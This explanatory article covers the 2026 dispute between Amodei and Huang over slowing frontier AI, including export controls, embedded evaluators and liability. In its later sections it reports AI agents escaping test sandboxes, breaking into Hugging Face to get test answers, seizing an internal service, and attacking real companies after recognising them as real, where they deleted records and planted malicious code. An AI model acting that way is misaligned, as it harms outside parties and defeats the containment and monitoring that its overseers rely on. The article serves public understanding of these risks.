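Until there was a deal, he wanted America to stay as far ahead as it could. He argued that democracies could safely slow down only while their companies kept a lead over China's, and he proposed protecting that lead for three to five years. He urged Washington to "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China" (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). He also wanted it to act against chip smuggling, Chinese companies' remote use of data centres abroad, and the theft of models. China's commerce ministry condemned the essay two days after it appeared.

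Huang probably had the most direct commercial reason of anyone at the lunch to dislike this part of the plan, since it would close off a large market for Nvidia's chips whether or not Amodei is right about the danger. Nobody has reported that he mentioned it on 29 September.

### Who endorsed the plan

*Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026) reproduces the reply Altman posted on the day the essay came out. He agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and wrote that OpenAI's leaders had been discussing it for weeks. He also called employee-like access for independent evaluators a great idea and promised that OpenAI would provide it too.

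Two days later he went further than Amodei on one point, saying OpenAI did not intend to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation. The next day OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The consumers who sued rely on both statements.

Parekh reported that Musk and DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, also publicly agreed that Saturday, and counted Nadella of Microsoft as a supporter. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, described Musk's response as favourable. A favourable response commits a company to far less than Altman's promise about evaluators, and outsiders can check whether any evaluators have arrived.

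Cheng (2026), in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, described a rare moment of agreement between the major laboratories, but noted that other forces were still pushing for acceleration. Huang had spoken against the slowdown two days before the essay appeared, and neither the US nor the Chinese government took up the idea. By the time Amodei sat down in the East Room, the heads of his main competitors had publicly agreed with him about the pace of AI development, so the executives who questioned him were not speaking for a united industry.

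### From disclosure to a slowdown

Between 2025 and September 2026, the remedies Amodei proposed changed more than the dangers he described. In 2025 he mostly wanted companies to tell the public more. Anthropic supported a California law and a similar bill in New York that would make developers disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents. He also opposed an attempt in Congress to stop states from regulating AI at all. His reasoning, he later explained, was that detailed rules could miss the real risks if they were written before anyone knew what form those risks would take.

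In January, Amodei (2026) wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that humanity was about to receive "almost unimaginable power" and that it was deeply unclear whether its institutions were mature enough to use it. Axios, which received the 38-page essay in advance, presented it in *Behind the Curtain* (2026) as a warning of damage to civilisation. Yet in the same essay Amodei told readers to avoid "doomerism", by which he meant both the belief that disaster is inevitable and a quasi-religious way of thinking about AI. He complained that in 2023 and 2024 some of the least sensible voices had used off-putting language and called for extreme actions without the evidence to justify them.

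By June, Amodei wanted binding rules. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he cited Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with unusual hacking ability, as proof that AI had become a matter of national security. He proposed that qualified outsiders test every model above a certain amount of training computation for four risks: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. Under his proposal, the government could block a model that failed, much as America's aviation regulator can ground an unsafe aircraft. He wrote that governments might need harsher measures if models later came to look less like aircraft and more like nuclear material that someone could turn into a weapon. According to Parekh, days after Amodei made the proposal, the government pulled Anthropic's best models off the market for about three weeks.

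Anthropic's proposals began to include slowing down that same month. Co-founder Jack Clark and Marina Favaro, who leads the company's research institute, called for a mechanism that would let developers and governments jointly slow or pause frontier work, Quartz reported. In late July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the American government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case it became necessary. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, according to Fortune (2026). By signing, he committed only to making a slowdown possible, but six weeks later he wanted the industry to slow down.

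In mid-August he had also published a long post on X defending Anthropic's approach to regulation and the way he talks about risk. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei defends his approach to regulation* (2026) described the debate over it as that weekend's big AI news. Amodei had therefore already given a long public answer to the complaint that Huang and the others reportedly made in September.

In his essays, Amodei is gentler about the accusation the Journal mentioned, that the White House and his competitors play down the risks. In June he thanked Trump's administration for an executive order that gave the government a slightly larger role. He also welcomed other companies' moves towards positions Anthropic already held, though he worried that all this was at least a year behind the technology. In September he wrote that it would be easy, but mistaken, to dismiss the July incident as one company's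 failure. Similar but less severe incidents had happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic, and he wanted every frontier company to act as if this one had been its own. He did not name any rival, though one that had dismissed the incident could take this as an accusation.

### What he had seen and what he was predicting

Amodei had good evidence for part of his case. OpenAI's agents attacked systems they had no reason to attack, and other companies reported milder versions of the same behaviour. By June, he wrote, AI models were writing most of the code at the major AI companies, so they were already helping to build their successors.

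The botnet is a prediction that depends on several things happening together. Agents would have to escape again and be able to seize and hold computers on a huge scale, with their alignment hardly improved. The people defending those computers would also have to fall behind, even though their AI will have improved too. Amodei wrote in November that well-directed AI is likely to be among the best defences against careless or malicious AI. The July incident supports the first condition but is little evidence for the others.

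Parekh called the botnet forecast the testable claim in the essay and expected an answer within the year. The forecast window runs from March to September 2027. But Amodei predicted what agents might be able to do, so the absence of an attack in that period would not prove him wrong. Good safeguards might have prevented one. A better test would be to release agents on a large imitation network and measure how far they spread.

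The three steps depend on such forecasts to very different degrees. The case for embedded evaluators rests almost entirely on what has already happened, since someone who finds the botnet fanciful could still want outsiders to examine how a company trains agents that attack strangers' computers. Checkpoints depend on the forecasts only slightly more, because they hardly burden developers if the dangerous abilities never appear. A general limit on the pace of progress depends on them most. Its drawbacks begin at once, and it makes sense only if Amodei is roughly right about how fast self-improvement will go and what researchers could achieve in an extra year or two.

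### Can anyone verify or enforce it?

A company that slows down alone loses customers to rivals that keep racing. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this to the prisoner's dilemma in game theory, where two parties would both do better by cooperating but each has a reason to cheat. Even a chief executive who sincerely wants everyone to slow down has to worry that a competitor is secretly training a better model. Amodei's answer is the embedded evaluator, whom he calls the key to verifying any promise about pace. If METR's staff were inside every laboratory, a company would find it much harder to hide a training run.

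In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), David Karpf, a scholar of political communication, objected mainly that seeing a violation does not stop it. Amodei had compared his evaluators to the supervisors whom governments place inside banks, but Karpf pointed out that bank supervisors have an effect only because governments back them with serious penalties. An evaluator at Anthropic can publish a damning report, but the company decides what to do about it. Karpf also doubted that the industry could restrain itself while it was making so much money, and observed that Amodei was worried enough to write the essay but not to delay Anthropic's share sale.

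This is a strong objection to the voluntary version of the plan but a weaker one to the whole plan, because Amodei had asked in June for testing to be backed by law and wanted governments to make embedded evaluators compulsory. In November he outlined a five-part law that included embedded evaluators and a speed limit on self-improvement. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him opposing any clause that would shield companies from liability merely because they had complied with the law. Congress has not passed such a law, so Karpf's description of the evaluators is accurate for now.

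Since September, Anthropic has committed on its own to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that it had also delayed training. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*, put the delay at six weeks or more, from November to January, and noted that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, compared with the 14 Anthropic has accepted. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström found Anthropic's offer almost too inadequate for words (Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*). The gap between 14 days and 60 to 90 probably reflects how much Amodei thinks one company can give up while its rivals carry on, which is also his argument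 for joint action.

Enforcement is hardest across borders, and Amodei's plan only partly addresses this problem. He wants an extra year or two. If American companies lead China's by less than that, taking the extra time would put them behind unless China also slows down or export controls hold it back. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argued that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than any American lead, so the United States should pause as soon as possible and try very hard to negotiate a deal. Amodei replies that the lead is large enough for reasonable precautions and that Washington has other ways to restrain China. Whether that is enough depends on how long alignment will take to solve and how far ahead American developers would still be with tighter chip controls, neither of which anyone has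 measured well.

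## What Huang has disputed in public

Huang had publicly disputed Amodei's views for more than fifteen months before the lunch. His reported question on 29 September could mean that Amodei is wrong about the danger, or that Amodei's language does harm even where he is right. Huang has made both complaints on the record. In an interview CBS broadcast nine days before the lunch, he also questioned the motives of people who give such warnings.

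### The quarrel before September 2026

Huang's best-known line about Amodei dates from 11 June 2025. At VivaTech, a trade show in Paris, he told Business Insider, "I pretty much disagree with almost everything he says", according to Benzinga's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Claps Back At Anthropic's Dario Amodei*. Amodei had recently forecast that AI could take half of all entry-level office jobs, and *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says he disagrees with almost everything* (Nolan, 2025) also treated the remark as part of a dispute about work. The remark is weak evidence of what Huang thought about extinction or runaway agents. Amodei has called Huang's statements about Anthropic a "bad faith distortion", as reported in Zuhair's *NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang and Anthropic’s Boss Argue Once Again*.

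Huang was gentler in March 2026. When asked at Nvidia's technology conference how Anthropic could have better handled its troubled contract negotiations with the Pentagon, he called the desire to warn people about the technology "really terrific" and added, "Warning is good, scaring is less good" (Bloomberg, *Nvidia’s Huang Urges Tech Leaders to Avoid AI Fearmongering*, 2026). Of all his public remarks, this is the closest to the question that the Journal's sources described. It concerns how executives talk, and he didn't deny that there was something to warn about.

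In July Huang went further, calling the idea that AI would end humanity "complete nonsense" in an interview with Axios at a factory opening in Fort Worth, Texas. He thought it more dangerous to scare workers and companies away from using AI, and he urged policymakers to consult more than "one or two" chief executives. He also suggested that some companies hoped for "regulations to their advantage". He named no one, but Anthropic and OpenAI were the companies pressing Washington hardest about the risks of the most advanced models.

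### Chips for China

Huang and Amodei disagree more sharply about whether Nvidia should sell advanced chips to China than about any other specific policy. Amodei compared such sales to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026. Huang replied on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast on 15 April.

techbugofall (2026), in *Jensen Huang Slams Dario Amodei's 'Nukes To North Korea' AI Chip Analogy*, quotes the main points of his answer. The computing power behind one advanced model under discussion was, he said, "abundantly available in China", so Americans had to begin by recognising that China already has chips. He called China an adversary and said he wanted the United States to win. But "turning them into an enemy, likely isn't the best answer", and he thought that dialogue, including between researchers, was probably the safest course. He had made a related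 point to Chinese state television on 20 July 2025, when he said that China's AI would keep advancing even without Nvidia, according to Geopolitechs.

If Huang is right about the supply, export controls cannot stop China from building a model of that kind, but they might still limit how many it builds. A developer with ten times the chips can run more experiments and more agents, and can train successors sooner. Amodei's argument is about keeping a lead of some years, which depends more on the quantity of chips than on whether China has enough for a single training run.

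The evidence on what happens when export controls loosen is mixed. In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to Chinese customers if the government received 25% of the proceeds, but Chinese regulators later blocked most of the sales, according to The News International's *Why Trump trusts Jensen Huang over AI safety warnings* (2026). Their decision fits Huang's claim that China is prepared to do without Nvidia. But in July the White House's top science official accused the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI of training its Kimi model on the outputs of Anthropic's technology, and said it had probably used Nvidia chips to do so. If he was right, those chips were helping a Chinese company catch up.

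The export question was still open after the lunch. *Trump plays down Blackwell export curbs as he backs Jensen Huang* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 1 December that Trump wanted Congress to let Huang "get back to business". (Blackwell chips are a newer generation than the H200.) Huang had resigned in November, and Nvidia's board reinstated him the same month. Trump took credit for the reinstatement in CBS News' *Trump says he spoke to Nvidia board*. On 3 December, Huang testified to the Senate Banking Committee and defended his earlier statements as truthful (Bell, 2026, *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony*).

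### Trump on speakerphone

Huang made most of his arguments against a slowdown in the two and a half weeks before the lunch. On 14 September, two days after Amodei's essay, Trump phoned while Huang was being interviewed at the All-In Summit in Los Angeles. Huang put him on speaker, and they talked in front of the audience for about five minutes.

Trump said "the robots will not be taking over" and called the whole thing a hoax. He described the push to slow AI as the work of political opponents or perhaps China, and praised data centres as the oil of the next 20 or 25 years. Huang told him, "We're going to make sure that everybody wins in the AI race of America." The Straits Times' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang puts Trump on speakerphone while downplaying AI risks* (2026), a Bloomberg story, reports that Huang agreed with the president and said he had seen through the complexities of the issue.

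Elsewhere in the same appearance, Huang said that Jacob Coxon, the researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic, had shown "great courage", and that organisations should take whistleblowers seriously. He rejected predictions of the end of the world as "not grounded in science". But he also thought a company should pause or slow down if its own people felt it was "out of control", Scribner (2026) reported in *Trump and Jensen Huang unite against AI doomers in surprise on-stage call*.

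The headline of PC Gamer's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang tells Trump the president 'saw through' AI doomsaying* presents Huang as agreeing that the warnings were a hoax, based on his words "you saw through all of that". Dina (2026), in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*, pointed out that he never used the word "hoax" himself. Dina is right about the wording, and it would be odd for Huang to praise a man's courage if he thought the man was spreading a hoax. But Huang had a microphone and a sitting president on the line, and he responded to the claim with a compliment instead of disputing it.

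### Dreamforce, Scotland and CBS

The next day both men appeared at Dreamforce in San Francisco, where Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, interviewed them separately on the main stage. Amodei, who went first, said that when a rival carmaker has trouble with its brakes, a good company examines its own record before blaming the rival, even if it believes its own cars are the safest. Later in the keynote Huang said, "We don't need any new laws. We don't need new regulations." Stanciuc (2026), in *“We don’t need any new laws,” Jensen Huang tells Dreamforce*, also reported that Benioff afterwards combined points from both men, saying that the laboratories can set their own pace and must be held accountable.

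In Scotland at about the same time, Huang discussed the cases in which AI models had broken into other organisations' systems. "There were incidents, and those incidents, thankfully, did no harm," he said. He also said that model developers, not chipmakers, are responsible for securing their products.

In an interview that CBS excerpted on 18 September and broadcast in full two days later, Huang put the chance that the world would end by 2030 at 0%. He accepted that concerns about AI safety were legitimate, but called the "doomsday narratives" irresponsible. He said the people behind them "must be doing it for ulterior reasons", though he did not know what those were. Hong (2026) quotes him at length in *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*.

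Huang made the remark about pausing at the All-In Summit, only four days before the excerpt. Dina wrote that weeks had separated the remark from the 0%, and saw a hardening between them. Huang's comments on other people's motives became harsher that month, but his advice to companies hardly changed. He told CBS "We should go as fast as we can, but not faster than we should", the same mixture of speed and restraint he had offered in Los Angeles.

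On the day of the lunch, Huang repeated in public that trust and innovation are compatible, and Stan credited him with leading the push to rename AI. He also signed the accord, in which the six companies acknowledged that it might eventually make sense to turn their controls into law. Two weeks earlier, at Dreamforce, he had said that no new laws were needed. He could reconcile the two positions by saying it is too soon for such laws, but by signing, he committed himself to being slightly more open to them than he was before.

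### Safety as an engineering problem

The Chinese financial news site 金融界 gives the fullest account of this argument in *AI巨头吵翻了！黄仁勋：AI不需要新法律* (2026). Huang reasons that AI is software running on computers, so engineers can control its risks as they do those of other software, by building safe places to test it and verifying it thoroughly before anyone relies on it. He told CBS that AI companies should put engineering resources into safety and verification, and that scaring people was unnecessary.

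Huang and Amodei agree on much of this. Amodei wants extra time so that researchers can work on alignment, which is engineering in a broad sense. They disagree about what this means for government. Aircraft safety, which Amodei used as a comparison in June, is also an engineering problem, and governments still ground unsafe aircraft. Even if engineers must do the work, it remains an open question who should check it and who may order them to stop.

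Agents are also harder to test than ordinary software, which weakens the analogy between them. An engineer who tests a payment program can write down what it should do for each kind of input and compare the results. Nobody can write such a list for an agent that chooses its own steps over several hours, so a good test result covers only the situations that the testers thought of. In the July incident, the test environment itself failed to contain OpenAI's agents. Huang can fairly answer that engineers should build better test environments. But it is hard to know when one is good enough for the next, more capable model, and Amodei wants outside evaluators and common standards for making that judgement.

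### Speed, safety and the moment of release

Huang calls the supposed trade-off between rapid innovation and safety a false choice. One version of this claim is persuasive, because some of the improvements customers pay for, such as accurate answers and obedient agents, also make a model safer. On Joe Rogan's podcast, Huang argued that developers were directing new computing power into accuracy, grounding (tying a model's answers to reliable information) and control, according to eWeek's *AI Isn’t Racing Toward Doom, Nvidia’s CEO Tells Rogan*.

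The two may well advance together over years, but they can still conflict in any particular month. If a model is finished on 1 March and a proper examination takes eight weeks, the company can either release it in March or examine it properly first. Huang concedes this whenever he tells companies to pause. Ingham (2026) reported in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says AI needs no new laws or regulations* that he advised companies at Dreamforce to "run as fast as you can" but to "take a pause" if they ever felt that things were not in control.

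Amodei replied at Dreamforce that, by his estimate, companies and society had so far extracted only 5% to 10% of the value of existing AI. If that is roughly right, businesses would still have plenty to gain from the models they already have, even if frontier development slowed. Nvidia would also still have chips to sell, because those models need computing power every time someone uses them. But Amodei did not derive the estimate from any published measurement.

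Huang says a company should not release a product if it has doubts about the product's function, performance or safety. ifeng reported that he offered this as an alternative to pleading with Washington to intervene. The rule is sensible for most products, because a car with faulty brakes hurts nobody while it stays in the factory.

An AI agent can do damage before it is released. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, so withholding the product would not have prevented the attack. A company may also use an unreleased model for its own research, where the public could not know how it behaved. Huang's wider advice to pause whenever control seems to be slipping covers training and testing, but it depends on the company noticing. The accord's monitoring and alarms partly address that problem, which may be one reason Huang was willing to promote it.

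### Markets, existing law and people outside the bargain

Huang's rule about release rests on his view that companies already have a reason to be careful without a regulator, because they lose customers and money if they ship a dangerous product. "The market forces are already there," he said at Dreamforce. He wants companies to answer for failures under existing law before legislators write rules specifically for AI.

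The best evidence for Huang's theory came the day before the lunch, when OpenAI halted the rollout of a model over safety concerns although no federal AI law required it to. OpenAI acted after weeks of public alarm and with Congress watching, but its leaders still gave up revenue while their rivals went on selling, as Huang's theory predicts companies will sometimes do.

Markets work less well when the victim is not a customer. Someone who buys a poor coding agent can cancel the subscription. But when OpenAI's agent harmed Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers, in July, it was because Hugging Face was in the agent's way, not because it had bought a bad product. Economists call this an externality, a cost that falls on people outside the transaction. Buyers may even prefer an agent that gets results by breaking into a stranger's server, as long as they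 never find out how.

Existing law is supposed to fill that gap. If an agent damages a company's server, the company can sue the developer for negligence, and the prospect of paying gives developers a reason to take care. This works tolerably for damage of the size seen so far, but badly for Amodei's botnet scenario, where damage would reach hundreds of billions of dollars. No court can collect more than a company owns, so developers have too little reason to guard against losses many times larger than their assets. Criminal law is limited too, because American computer-crime statutes mostly punish intentional intrusion, and a developer whose agent breaks into a system usually did not intend it to.

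Lawsuits also come after the harm, and liability alone does not provide a power to act before it. A bill before Congress, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require developers of the most advanced systems to keep the ability to shut them down. It would also let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown if a system showed signs of running out of control in a way that could cause a catastrophe. Wallstreetcn's *黄仁勋：AI安全无需新立法，市场力量已足够* (2026) described the bill alongside Huang's remarks. Huang's argument is strong for faulty products and moderate accidents, but weakest for the rare, very large harm to third parties that Amodei is most worried about.

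Huang's statement that the incidents did no harm needs a similar qualification. Amodei had conceded nearly as much about July, so the two men barely differ on the facts. Huang may even know more than most people about what happened at Hugging Face, the victim. On 3 September, in CNBC's *Nvidia Founder & CEO Jensen Huang and Hugging Face CEO Clément Delangue* (2026), the two chief executives discussed Nvidia's agreement to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion, and Nvidia had presumably looked into the intrusion first. Huang and Amodei disagree about what people can infer from a harmless intrusion about the next one. Air accident investigators study near misses because the same fault can kill people on another day, but a near miss does not show how likely that is.

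### The waiver, and rivals who keep going

Huang told CBS viewers to "read between the lines" of the proposals from AI companies. He said the companies were asking "to be relieved of the laws we do have" rather than for more laws. He was clearly referring to the narrow waiver from competition law that Amodei had requested for certain safety conversations. Aidan Gomez, whose company Cohere builds language models for businesses and governments, more bluntly called the plan for leading laboratories to set standards together "a cartel by any other name".

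Huang's remark is half right about Amodei's position. Amodei did ask for relief from one law, but he also wanted testing and embedded evaluators to be compulsory. Huang's summary omits that Amodei wanted more regulation overall.

The suspicion behind the remark is still reasonable. Large companies have often used safety standards to keep small ones out, and a standard written by four or five leading laboratories might require tests that only they can afford. Cohere would have to comply with it too. A waiver limited to sharing test methods and warnings about incidents would carry little of this risk, far less than an agreement on how fast to release better models.

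On CBS, Huang also addressed the problem of rivals who keep going, which is Amodei's reason for wanting joint action. Dina reported that he urged full speed whatever other companies were doing, but added that the industry would not release products until they were ready. If every company did both, none would need a waiver.

Companies watch each other, and they tend to relax their standard for "ready" when a competitor launches. Suppose one laboratory's managers think two more months of testing would reduce the chance of a serious intrusion from 2% to 1%. With no rival in sight, they may well take the time. If they would lose a tenth of their customers to a rival's launch, they will be tempted to call the model ready now. No one could easily prove them wrong, because at 2% an intrusion probably won't happen. Most of the extra risk would fall on strangers. Huang would have to reply that buyers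 reward caution enough to offset this temptation. That is plausible for a bank choosing a supplier, but doubtful in a market where customers switch when a better model appears.

### Is the chance zero?

Huang put the chance of the world ending by 2030 at 0%. That is a narrower claim than his "complete nonsense" in July, and he was answering people who had named the same date. Coxon had said that people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. When asked on Rogan's podcast about an AI takeover in general, Huang had called it "extremely unlikely". The two statements are compatible, since something can be very unlikely over a century and close to impossible within four years.

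Taken literally, though, a probability of zero is a belief that no evidence could change. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of evidence, multiplies the starting probability by a factor that reflects how well the evidence fits, and zero multiplied by anything is zero. A person who truly started at zero would not change their mind even after watching agents seize half the internet. Huang surely meant that the chance is too small to plan around. But for a loss as large as human extinction, the difference between zero and one in a thousand would matter a great deal to policy. Dina noted that the laboratories themselves publish risk estimates and capability thresholds rather than claiming the risk is zero.

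Huang has a stronger case when he says that the predictions are not grounded in science. No one has observed an AI catastrophe, and no tested theory exists for calculating the odds of one. Amodei's 25% estimate from 2025 was a judgement that did not rest on any measured frequency. Huang has no scientific basis for 0% either, for the same reasons. This lack of evidence justifies wide uncertainty, and people can reasonably disagree about how much precaution that calls for.

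Huang has also complained that frightening people is itself harmful. If fear keeps hospitals or small firms from adopting useful tools, they lose the benefits. This is a fair point about tone and emphasis, but it would apply even to true warnings, so it doesn't help anyone decide whether the warnings are true.

### Where the two men agree

Huang and Amodei both accept that AI safety is a legitimate concern and that a company should hold back a model it cannot control. Both expect enormous benefits from the technology, and neither wants to freeze it. Amodei complained in January about "doomerism" and off-putting language, a complaint similar to Huang's distinction between warning and scaring. Both want the United States to stay ahead of China and favour talking to it, though Huang spoke of dialogue among researchers and Amodei hopes for agreements between governments.

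Their dispute is much narrower than September's headlines implied. Huang would leave each company to decide when to slow down and let customers and courts punish mistakes. Amodei thinks competition distorts that decision, and he wants outsiders to check it and rivals to be bound by the same standard.

### What each company stands to gain

Nvidia's revenue rose from $17 billion in 2021 to $215 billion in its most recent full financial year. In late August 2026 it reported that quarterly sales and earnings had both more than doubled in a year, according to a CNBC transcript (2026). Talk of a slowdown threatens that growth. On 14 September, the first trading day after Amodei's essay, Nvidia's shares fell 3.4%, a loss of about $170 billion for a company worth about $5 trillion. Huang would also gain from looser export controls, whatever their effect on safety.

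Nvidia is a major partner and supplier of Anthropic and profits when it grows, so Huang was criticising the leader of a company whose success is good for his own. If Anthropic slowed down, it would probably buy fewer chips. But if dramatic claims about Claude's abilities bring Anthropic more customers, Nvidia benefits from those claims too.

Anthropic's interests are just as large. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, and a belief that its models are powerful enough to be dangerous might attract investors as well as alarm them. Tight rules could burden smaller competitors more than Anthropic, and keeping chips from China would hold back rivals such as Moonshot. A coordinated slowdown would let Anthropic take more care without losing ground to OpenAI. Huang hinted at this kind of motive shortly before the essay, while discussing alarm over AI and cybersecurity at a Goldman Sachs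 conference: "What better way to create demand than to create a problem." Demand for AI-driven security would also increase demand for Nvidia's chips.

The warning in Anthropic's prospectus about catastrophic or existential risks is poor evidence that Amodei is right or that he was trying to raise the share price. American securities law requires a company selling shares to disclose the serious risks to its business, and shareholders can sue over what it leaves out, so its lawyers have good reason to include remote dangers. The warning does show that Anthropic told investors roughly what Amodei had been telling the public.

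In *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*, Mowshowitz described Huang as "doubtless talking his agenda and book", meaning that he was promoting what he stands to profit from. Huang said much the same about the people who warn of doom. Both charges may be accurate, but a motive for making a claim doesn't show that the claim is false, so each side's claims still have to be checked against the evidence.

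A speaker's interest in the outcome affects how much weight a bare assertion deserves. If Huang would call the danger overstated whether or not it was, his saying so is not evidence either way, and a listener should rely on whatever else is known. The same applies to Amodei's warnings. Interest matters most where outsiders have to take a chief executive's word, for example about what a company has seen in unpublished tests, and least where they can examine the logs or the code.

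Statements that go against the speaker's interest deserve more attention. Huang gained nothing obvious by praising a researcher who had accused the industry of gambling with people's lives, or by saying that companies should pause if they lose control. Amodei gained little by disclosing that Anthropic's models had entered other organisations' systems without permission.

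## What incident reports and model tests show

In summer 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each disclosed unauthorised-access incidents involving their models. The companies have logs of these events, and outsiders have begun to examine some of them, so the incidents are better evidence about Amodei's warnings than anything he or Huang has said.

Amodei's warnings about hacking combine a claim about ability with a claim about alignment. The danger he describes requires a model that is skilled enough to do serious damage and that acts against its user's instructions. A model could have either trait without the other, and most of the incidents are good evidence for only one.

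### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, during an internal test called ExploitGym that measures whether models can find and exploit security flaws. Two models took part, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. The prototype was responsible for most of the activity. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally stop its models from hacking, to measure their full ability, and relied on an isolated network to contain them. The agents escaped the network and, according to OpenAI (2026), broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to the test, which they inferred might be there.

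Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the intruders reached a limited set of internal datasets and several of the passwords and keys that its services use. The company found no sign of tampering with its public models and datasets. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (2026) adds that the agents reached five customer datasets, which appeared to be related to the test, and got into four accounts at other online services. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that agents gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own cloud infrastructure, though OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data.

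Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first, through an AI-based alarm system, and announced it on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI did not detect suspicious activity on its own side until 19 July, six days after the intrusion had ended. It linked the two the next day and disclosed this publicly on 21 July. Before OpenAI's disclosure, Hugging Face had tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but their safety filters blocked its requests because they could not distinguish them from an attacker's. It instead used GLM-5.2, a freely downloadable model, on its own machines.

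The warning signs went back two months. In an August technical report, OpenAI described an agent that had been asked on 8 May, during a training run, to complete a spreadsheet. The task required files the agent couldn't reach, so it tried and failed to break through an internal service to get them. Later in May, agents began to leave each other messages on the same service, and some got onto the internet.

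On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm about agents in an ExploitGym test. On-call staff investigated, linked the activity to the test and advised that nobody needed to stop it. A week later the agents had overloaded the internal service, and investigators found that the agents had taken control of it. OpenAI shut it down on 5 July, made repairs and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. By the next day agents were on the internet again.

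This is the best evidence for Amodei's claim about ability. The agents found previously unknown flaws in the systems of two technically skilled companies, and hundreds of agents coordinated the work. The evidence on alignment is more mixed. Nobody asked the agents to attack Hugging Face, but OpenAI had told them to hack something and had removed the usual restraints. The spreadsheet case did much less damage but is more troubling in one respect, because that agent's task had nothing to do with hacking.

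### Anthropic's four cases and Meta's

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to begin searching its own records on 23 July. By the next day it had found three cases, which it disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) on 30 July. A fourth followed on 9 September. All four took place in exercises built by Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking skills. In these exercises, the model must break into a fictional organisation's machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Anthropic told each model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the model connected to the internet.

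The earliest case dates from January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Muncaster (2026) reports in *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* that the model accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to abandon the task. A second fault in the test setup prevented it from stopping, and it tried to give up seven more times. It then got into an unrelated party's machine and read one person's personal information. The run ended only when the model used up its computing allowance.

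Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that happened to have the same name as the fictional target. In four runs it got into the company's systems, reached several hundred rows of live data and deleted some records. In all four, the model recognised that the company was real and carried on. Anthropic judged the harm to be the most serious of the first three cases.

Claude Mythos 5 placed harmful code in a public software library. The library removed it within an hour, but 15 outside systems had already run it. One of them belonged to a security company, and the model then entered that company's database. In the remaining case, an internal research model compromised one company's application but stopped once it identified the target as real. Anthropic later reran that model from similar points in the log and found that it usually continued, so it may have stopped the first time by luck.

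The affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not noticed anything. Anthropic missed the January case in its first search, which covered 141,006 test runs. Staff found it in August while gathering records for METR to examine. The company then scanned about 481 million records and found nothing else as severe.

Meta disclosed its case on 5 August. A Reuters story in Claims Journal, *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* (2026), relays a report that the model was Muse Spark 1.1 and that it breached an unnamed company and altered its internal systems. Reuters did not say when the intrusion happened or how Meta learned of it. Irregular had run this test too, and called the cause the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed the week before. Anthropic's review therefore probably uncovered Meta's case as well.

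Test environments from one contractor, Irregular, were behind all four cases at Anthropic and the one at Meta, so these are not five independent warnings. They are much better evidence that Irregular's setup was faulty than that AI companies in general cannot contain their models. Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* (2026) reports that experts attribute the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents to preventable weaknesses in environments that people had built.

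In another case, the models had internet access by design, not because of a configuration mistake. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, gave them access for its own hacking tests. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that the institute documented 19 actions by Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. This was one of a series of disclosures about models that had acted without approval. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) confirms that Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet in the institute's tests.

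### Why Anthropic changed its explanation

In July Anthropic concluded that its first three incidents were closer to operational failures than to alignment failures. The models had repeatedly written in their reasoning notes that they were in a simulation, and if they believed this, they had done what Anthropic asked.

Anthropic withdrew that conclusion in September, after its researchers tested whether the stated belief explained the behaviour. They took the Mythos 5 log, edited the evidence so that the surroundings looked more clearly real, and let the model continue. The model became more likely to mention possible harm to real people, but its actions barely changed. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

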